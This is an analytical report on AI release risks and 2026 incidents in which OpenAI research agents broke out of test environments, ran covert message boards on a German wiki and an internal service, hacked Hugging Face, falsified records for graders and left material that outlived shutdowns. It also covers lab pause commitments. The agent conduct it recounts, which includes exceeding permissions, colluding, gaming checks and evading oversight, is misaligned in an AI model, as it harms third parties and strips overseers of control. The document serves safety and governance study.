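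For a single release, the right question is how much harm the model would add beyond what available models already allow. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. Moonshot applied similar reasoning when it said it did not want K3.1 Pro to extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's hacking test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the uncut version would have scored almost five points above it.

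The answer depends heavily on the baseline, though. K3.1 Pro added nothing on this test compared with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but it added 48 points compared with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published about three months earlier. If developers each compare their model with the best one already available, they can all conclude that they are adding little risk, even as the total rises a long way. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models to lower the baseline again. Defenses can improve in the meantime, so a release doesn't necessarily make people less safe, but small increases in risk need a limit on their total as well as on each one.

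### How much hardware a copy needs

A large model is no use to someone who can't run it. The weights alone take up a lot of memory, even when compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. The last column of this table shows how many processors, with 80 GB of memory each, are needed to hold the weights and leave some memory free for running the model.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Processors |
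|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | None: a good laptop is enough |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 32.5 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Few people own 18 such processors, so most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 will go through a hosting company, which can screen requests, close accounts and respond to a government order. If the main hosts agreed to stop offering a dangerous model of this size, they could end much of its use without recalling any copies.

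Hardware is a weaker barrier to a well-funded criminal group or a government. Renting 18 processors at a few dollars an hour each costs less than $100 an hour, and the provider may not ask what they are for. GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills worried Anthropic, needs only a few processors. Users can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model may fit on a single machine.

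### How far open models trail closed ones

Since nobody can recall an open model, it matters how long the public has to prepare before one catches up with the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index of abilities. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

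Other estimates of the lag between open and closed models are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In another Epoch AI publication, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking skills of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Open models may therefore seem closer to closed models than they are when developers can prepare for the test.

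The best open models also still fail at many long attacks. According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

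Defenders can use the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills. Fasano and colleagues reported that these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Governments and open developers can also watch how people misuse a closed model before deciding whether to allow the same ability in an open one.

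After a flaw is found, someone has to fix it and users have to install the update. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, which fits within a lag of 6 to 7 months but not one of 64 days. A fix can also help an attacker. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can be visible before it reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

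The lag also limits what a developer of closed models can achieve by withdrawing one. If Anthropic had shut down Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, Moonshot would still have released a model of similar general ability to the public 64 days later. A shutdown can permanently end the harm done through Anthropic's own service, but it keeps the ability out of circulation only until someone publishes an equivalent model.

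## OpenAI's research agents, May to July 2026: late stops and activity that outlived them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not published the models' weights and ran them on systems it controlled, so it could end the test at any time. No customer depended on the test. Even so, OpenAI did not stop it until 55 days after staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions. During the same weeks, other OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and wrote pages faster than its moderator could delete them.

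In both cases OpenAI had set large numbers of agents to work on separate tasks, in sessions called runs, to train a model or measure its abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they found places to leave notes for one another. The notes grew into message boards where agents swapped answers, asked for help and discussed ways to cheat.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found thousands of posts by AI agents there while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) quotes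 Larsen's count of about 18,000 posts, while news reports of the same research give figures from 15,000 upwards. The agents signed their posts with 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

The researchers believe OpenAI had given these agents timed tasks that involved looking up information on the web. The agents were allowed to read websites but not to write on them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, took these dates from the researchers' report.

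| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki. |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki. |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and begins to remove them. |
| 16 June | Activity surges. Agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week. |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order. They start making backup copies with names that begin with "ZZZ". |
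| 22 June | The edits stop. |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on a different topic. |

Over five days in June, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Business Today. If both are daily figures, as they appear to be, the backlog grew by 300 pages a day and reached 1,500 after five days. At 100 pages a day, the moderator would then have needed another 15 days to clear it. More generally, if agents create c pages a day for t days and a moderator deletes d pages a day, the cleaning left over when the agents stop takes

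(c − d) × t / d

days. With these figures, each extra day of activity adds three days of cleaning. A moderator who worked twice as fast would have had five days of work left instead of 15. But at any speed below 400 pages a day, the backlog would have kept growing until someone stopped the agents.

The cleanup lasted five weeks after 22 June, presumably because pages from before those five days also had to be deleted. The moderator deleted pages one by one in the evenings, which took tens of hours. The backup pages made the job harder because someone deleting pages alphabetically reaches "ZZZ" last. The moderator might never have reached them while the backlog was growing.

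The moderator noticed the agents nine days after they began posting on DseWiki but could only repair the damage, and the edits continued for another 20 days. The wiki was unavailable in early September, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026).

### What OpenAI confirmed about the wiki

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not say when it had learned of the activity.

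Before that statement, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, reported that about half of the agents used names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses.

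It is still uncertain why the edits stopped. Visitors using OpenAI internet addresses came to the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the activity ended. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the runs could also have reached their scheduled end. The cause of the edits on 1 and 2 July is equally uncertain, because a shutdown may have missed some agents or OpenAI may have started new ones.

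If the researchers are right, OpenAI took four weeks to detect the activity, then stopped the agents within about a day of looking at the wiki. However, two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Their article was published on 4 September, which suggests the officials learned of it in July or August rather than June. Both accounts could be true if the employees who visited the wiki in June did not tell senior officials.

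The researchers' dates may also cover only part of the activity. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, and Byrd said the new findings pointed to activity "both before and after the time window" of the original report.

### Five warnings before the Hugging Face test stopped

ExploitGym is a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking to find out the most its models could do. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to keep working on difficult tasks. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had tried to keep all the agents off the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to post messages to one another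 and to get onto the internet.

OpenAI described the warnings and its responses in a technical report on the incident. The last column of this table gives the number of days from each warning to 20 July, by which date OpenAI had stopped the test.

| Date | Warning | Response | Days to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The runs continue. | 55 |
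| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. | 23 |
| 5 July | The agents' heavy use has crashed the internal service. Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI takes the service offline and closes the known security holes. It resumes hacking tests on 7 July. | 15 |
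| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data. | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on the internal service. | OpenAI investigates and stops the test. | 1 |

The May sighting came while OpenAI was still training the research models. Acting on it might have prevented several more weeks of agents practicing this behavior. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled the July incident did not know how significant the message board was.

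A lack of information explains less about the decision on 27 June, because the responders had traced the alert to the right test and had seen that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. Stopping the run would also have caused little disruption. OpenAI lost about two days of testing to the interruption in early July, which gives some idea of what it would lose to a false alarm. The commercial reasons that O'Brien and colleagues gave for a developer to hesitate, such as lost revenue and broken customer products, hardly applied. Staff may have found the alert easy to dismiss because they expected suspicious activity from agents in a hacking test.

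On 5 July the responders treated the problem mainly as a break-in through faulty software. They removed the agents' access, reported one flaw to the software's maker and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this contained the incident without fixing its cause. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reported that OpenAI took no precautions against further message-passing because officials had not noticed it. The responders on 27 June had noticed it, but what they knew had not reached the people at the company who needed it.

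The agents had a new message board by the evening of 8 July, a day after testing resumed. On 11 July they ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level control over several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

### How long the stop took

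Counting from 11 July, the time to stop was nine days, about eight for detection and about one for decision and execution together. This was a gap even though OpenAI's exit worked, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two or three days and the harm was complete well before the stop.

Even if OpenAI had noticed the first command on 11 July immediately, a response like the one on 19 and 20 July might have come too late. That response took up to a day, and the agents needed only 13 hours to gain broad control. An automatic halt could have acted sooner, but someone would have had to decide in advance which signs should trigger it.

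If the harmful behavior began with the forbidden internet access in May, stopping it took 55 days. Detection would account for almost none of that time, since an internal team saw the behavior at about the time it began. Most of the 55 days passed because the news did not reach the right people and because those who did investigate let the runs continue or restarted them. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

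Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. If employees did shut down the wiki agents on 22 June, a prompt warning could have reached the on-call staff before they decided on 27 June to let the run continue. They would then have seen that agents were building message boards in more than one place, so repairing one service could not solve the problem. But the staff already had direct evidence from their own systems when they made that decision, so a report about an obscure wiki might not have changed their minds.

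### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of testing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

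Based on these counts, OpenAI could probably have detected the activity sooner by reading a random sample of agents' records. If there were 20,000 agents, 6% of them used the board, and a sample of 50 agents' records would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one participant. With 50,000 agents, the sample would have needed about 125 records for the same chance. The records were too long for a person to check quickly, but another AI model could have read them as they came in.

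Reading all 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would have taken about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Wijk and colleagues gave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, because they believed an automatic grader would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. If agents learned to falsify those logs too, random checks would be much less useful.

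The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI knew about it. Activity on the message board peaked on 11 July and fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended early on 12 July. Hugging Face had also noticed the attack and acted to stop it. OpenAI's halt on 20 July therefore came too late to help Hugging Face, but it stopped agents that had turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

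Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of it. The investigation did not cover the agents' behavior in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident. The lags calculated above therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account.

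The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They praised the company for giving them more access to data when they asked. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, saw a conflict of interest because such groups depend on the companies they investigate. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he told Nolan.

### Why the activity outlived the runs

Persistence means that an agent's activity or effects continue after someone has stopped or cleaned up the run that began them. An agent can leave behind something useful that a later agent finds, so persistence does not require an agent to escape or restart itself.

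Earlier runs had left stolen keys and code in a part of OpenAI's internal service that any agent could read. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. The second model did not have to repeat the earlier agents' work, so the damage it could do depended partly on what OpenAI had failed to remove. If staff judge a new model by its own abilities alone, they will underestimate what it can do in an environment that other agents have already broken into.

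The wiki agents deliberately left material for one another. According to Seetharaman and Satter, they discussed ways to preserve their messages after a shutdown. The "ZZZ" pages also preserved messages, by protecting them from the moderator. To end this kind of activity, a person has to stop the agents first and then remove what they wrote. Agents that are still running will make new copies, and the next group of agents can start from any messages left in place.

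Training can also make a behavior persist. The agents that rebuilt OpenAI's internal message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and some agents had scored well by using forbidden channels. OpenAI's later review found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the model. Erasing the old board in early July removed its messages but did not change the model's tendency to build a new board.

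Rolling back the service was therefore not enough to remove the tendency. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or return to a version from before it learned the behavior. Willison raised the possibility that training had also taught the model which wiki to use, so that later agents knew where to look from the start. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The last kind of persistence involved a copy that OpenAI's shutdown missed. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and a developer may keep and run many checkpoints of one model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and had locked down its weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of the models derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.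 That copy was handling little traffic, so it may have done no harm. Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took 18 days to shut down the last known copy.

Responders also had a lot to clean up after the runs stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They then began rebuilding the affected cluster and its database. An operator that owns the systems can clean up much faster than a wiki moderator deleting pages by hand, but it first has to know what to look for.

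### The case that these were unusual conditions

OpenAI described the July incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Removing impossible tasks, or letting agents give up on them, would take away much of the pressure to break the rules.

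OpenAI's products also have protections that the test lacked. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions the company gives its customers. If the number of attackers also fell a hundredfold, 700 would become seven, and they might have achieved very little, since the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries. In another safeguard, a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sample OpenAI tested.

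OpenAI called some of these results preliminary, and it designed the measurements after it knew what had gone wrong. The results still give good reason to think that OpenAI's customers faced much less danger than Hugging Face did. They are less reassuring about research, because a developer that wants to know the most a model can do has to switch off some safeguards, and then depends more on noticing trouble and stopping the test. Mowshowitz pointed out that the wiki incident also weakens the argument that a hacking test was to blame, because those agents were only looking up information.

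The halts worked, which is the strongest point in OpenAI's favor. Agents stopped when their run ended, and no one has reported a copy of the research model operating outside the company's control. In both incidents, OpenAI appears to have taken about a day to stop most of the activity after deciding to act. But some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so developers cannot assume that every halt will go this smoothly.

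OpenAI had a usable exit in both incidents but was slow to see that it needed one. Other incidents took even longer to come to light. OpenAI disclosed four more in October. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI also paused some of its training in August, and it has promised to change how it detects incidents and decides what to do about them. It plans to put incident response under central control, which should help a sighting like the one in May reach someone who can stop a run. It is also spending more computing power on automatic monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This kind of monitoring may become less effective with newer models. Nolan reported that OpenAI's own tests of Astra, a model it released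 in September, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior.

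## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and the promises labs make about pausing

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work three times in 2026, each time after its models had bypassed restrictions, and later restarted most of it. Two of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earns a high score.

| Announced | What stopped | What continued |
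|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Employees' use of one long-running model | Work on the model and its safeguards |
| 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run, which was still on hold at the announcement; many jobs involving hacking or the upcoming model Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October | ChatGPT and the API |

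### July: a model that kept trying

OpenAI had designed the first of these models to work alone for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a small group of employees then began using it. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test it had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed test environment, then published the results on GitHub.

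OpenAI withdrew the employees' access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to a result nobody would have approved.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to end every program the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

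The pause must have caused little disruption, since so few people had been using the model. But it did not undo one small effect. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest credited its method. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced one of them. The method was a harmless way to train small language models faster, but OpenAI would have had no better chance of retracting a dangerous method.

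OpenAI published this account on 20 July, while its staff were still cleaning up after the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused a model that a few employees were using under close monitoring, but it did not yet monitor every research run in which models used tools.

### August: two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI began the August pause because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped research runs immediately after the break-in if its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then examined the runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

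A run could restart once it met stricter security requirements. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. For the largest planned run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved well and the safeguards worked. OpenAI set these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure for only one part of that cost. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and this use continues after a pause ends. OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Computing power was already scarce. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing subscribers, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI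 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI also changed how staff must respond to the most serious alerts. The monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the new rule had been in force on 27 June and the system had rated that day's alert as serious enough, staff would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

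### September: a small incident and an 11-day pause

On 20 September a research model in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the training run didn't end until about two and a half hours after that. The automatic stop failed and someone had to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

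OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. It still paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also wanted to confirm that its fixes worked and run more simulated attacks.

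OpenAI never restarted the run that caused the incident. It planned a new run with more training against such behavior, although the original run had already penalized escape attempts. The company therefore lost 11 days and the work done in the original run.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

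Customers could use ChatGPT and the API throughout, so the main commercial reason to hesitate was that rivals could keep training while OpenAI waited.

### Thirty-five seconds out of 45 minutes

In November OpenAI promised to halt its models faster. According to its *Control Room*, it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The promise covers every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research systems, including training, testing and data processing.

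Suppose that detecting a problem takes 15 minutes, as in September, and deciding what to do takes the full 30 minutes that staff now have. The time to stop is then

15 min + 30 min + 35 s = 45 min 35 s

and the 35 seconds are about 1% of it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would save that 1%. Halving the decision time would save 33%.

A quick halt matters more when people are quick to order it. If the person who began the review in September had immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the behavior began, instead of about 2 hours and 48 minutes.

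Forty-five minutes is also much shorter than the nine days in July. A stop that fast would have prevented most of the damage to Hugging Face, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database.

The number of agents matters too. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. That many agents do a combined 7,500 hours of work in 45 minutes, including about 97 hours in the last 35 seconds.

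OpenAI's 35-second promise applies only to research. Before a public release, employees use a new model in their ordinary work, and the model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this step a major change in risk. It monitors all use of its most advanced models at this stage, but it has not published a time limit for stopping them.

An agent that goes silent within 35 seconds could also leave programs running, like the ones OpenAI's responders had to shut down on 20 July.

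### OpenAI's promise to halt development

Long before 2026, developers had promised to pause. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised them to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the planned safety measures were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features companies' policies share.

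If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The commitment covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. It therefore tied the commitment to what a model can do, so that a halt could come before anyone was hurt.

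OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. An internal group of senior staff advises on safeguards. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject that advice.

Astra was the first test of the promise. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might be at the Critical level, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Some training continued in August under the stricter security rules, and OpenAI released the model in September with stronger safeguards. The promise led OpenAI to tighten its controls quickly, but it did not require a complete stop or a pause of any particular length.

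The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause rests on the same reasoning as the marginal risk argument for open weights, and small adjustments can add up in the same way. OpenAI is required to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but how much this limits the adjustments depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are.

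The clause appears to have remained in force until at least September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it also used the framework to classify Astra. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause could still change or disappear.

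It is also unclear how many people remained to apply the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 went further. It defined levels of danger, set safety measures for each, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions added an exception, much like OpenAI's, that let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards.

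In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

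Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought a single company could not achieve the strongest security measures without government help.

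Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but took it as a sign that society was not ready for the risks. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment setting off an alarm. Collingridge described this slow kind of gap. A fixed threshold can be badly placed, but a lab has to make a decision when it is reached.

A simple calculation shows what Anthropic's main argument requires. Suppose that two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

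1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If one of them stops, the chance falls to 10%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the other developer's risk from 10% to more than 19%. That could happen if the careful company left the field for years, taking its safety research and influence with it. A two-week pause seems much less likely to have that effect. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended stop than against a short one.

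### What the companies did in practice

In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But around the same time, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had got out of a test environment. It then paused nonessential training, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong.

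Anthropic paused some training after withdrawing its formal promise to do so, and OpenAI paused although a clause in its policy let it lower its safeguards in response to rivals. Two cases are little evidence, but they suggest that an embarrassing incident did more to bring about a pause than policy wording did. This is only partly reassuring, because a pause that follows an incident comes after at least some harm.

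### Whether a costly pause is still an exit

A developer that will pause only if its rivals do too resembles the investor with a stop-limit order. The developer wants to pause, but only if it loses little by doing so, and it may lose the most when several companies are close to the same breakthrough. Its plan to pause, like the investor's order, can work in ordinary conditions and fail in an emergency.

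This matters for the value of q, the chance that an exit works when a system is harmful. A technically reliable halt is not enough, because someone also has to be willing to use it. Suppose the halt works 99% of the time, but competition means that the company would order it in only 60% of the cases that call for it. Then

q = 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594

In the earlier example with a harm of 400, deploying was better than waiting only if q was above 0.875. Improving the machinery from 99% to 100% would raise q by less than one percentage point, while raising the company's willingness from 60% to 90% would bring q to 0.891, above that threshold. If competition is strongest when models are most powerful, the company's willingness is also subject to wrong-way risk.

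OpenAI's record shows that a leading developer can pause training for a few weeks and remain competitive. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and it still released Astra between them. But Moonshot's open model matched a leading closed Anthropic model after only 64 days, so a developer that paused for a few months could lose its whole lead. In Gan's scenario, the safety work needed to stay within the risk ceiling takes at least 17 months.

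A short pause counts as an exit if it is meant to repair a known fault, such as a hole in a test environment. It is a poor exit from a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, because the company would have to stay paused until someone solved it, and no company has shown that it would wait that long alone.

### Proposals for shared checks

Pausing costs a company less if its rivals pause too. Suppose continuing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 500, so a pause is worth 50 to it. The company will continue if pausing alone costs it 80 in lost business, but all the companies do better to pause together if that costs each of them 20. Each also needs a way to confirm that the others have stopped, since a company that secretly continued could gain a lead.

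Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting in September about the idea of OpenAI and rival companies pausing voluntarily, but that agreement may be difficult. The leading developers had already signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios wrote that "pacing" was a blander word than "pausing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers, with governments changing incentives and helping with monitoring. The company promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon". In another policy statement, OpenAI offered to develop voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". It also wanted countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

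These statements leave out the most important details of a shared threshold, which would need an agreed test, a score at which every developer stops, and someone other than the developers to check the results. At present each company chooses its own thresholds. If two companies define a critical level of hacking ability differently, one may have to stop while the other can continue without breaking its promise.

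Competition law is another obstacle, because it may bar rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. TechSpot reported that public calls by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could remove much of this problem by ordering or approving a halt. A voluntary agreement would also not bind any developer that refused to join, including companies abroad that publish open weights.

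One of OpenAI's proposals needs no agreement with rivals. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A run would then stop by default, instead of continuing as it normally does until someone finds a reason to stop it. Finding one took weeks in June and July. The protection depends on who reviews the documents, because a company in a hurry could accept weak evidence from its own staff.

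In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

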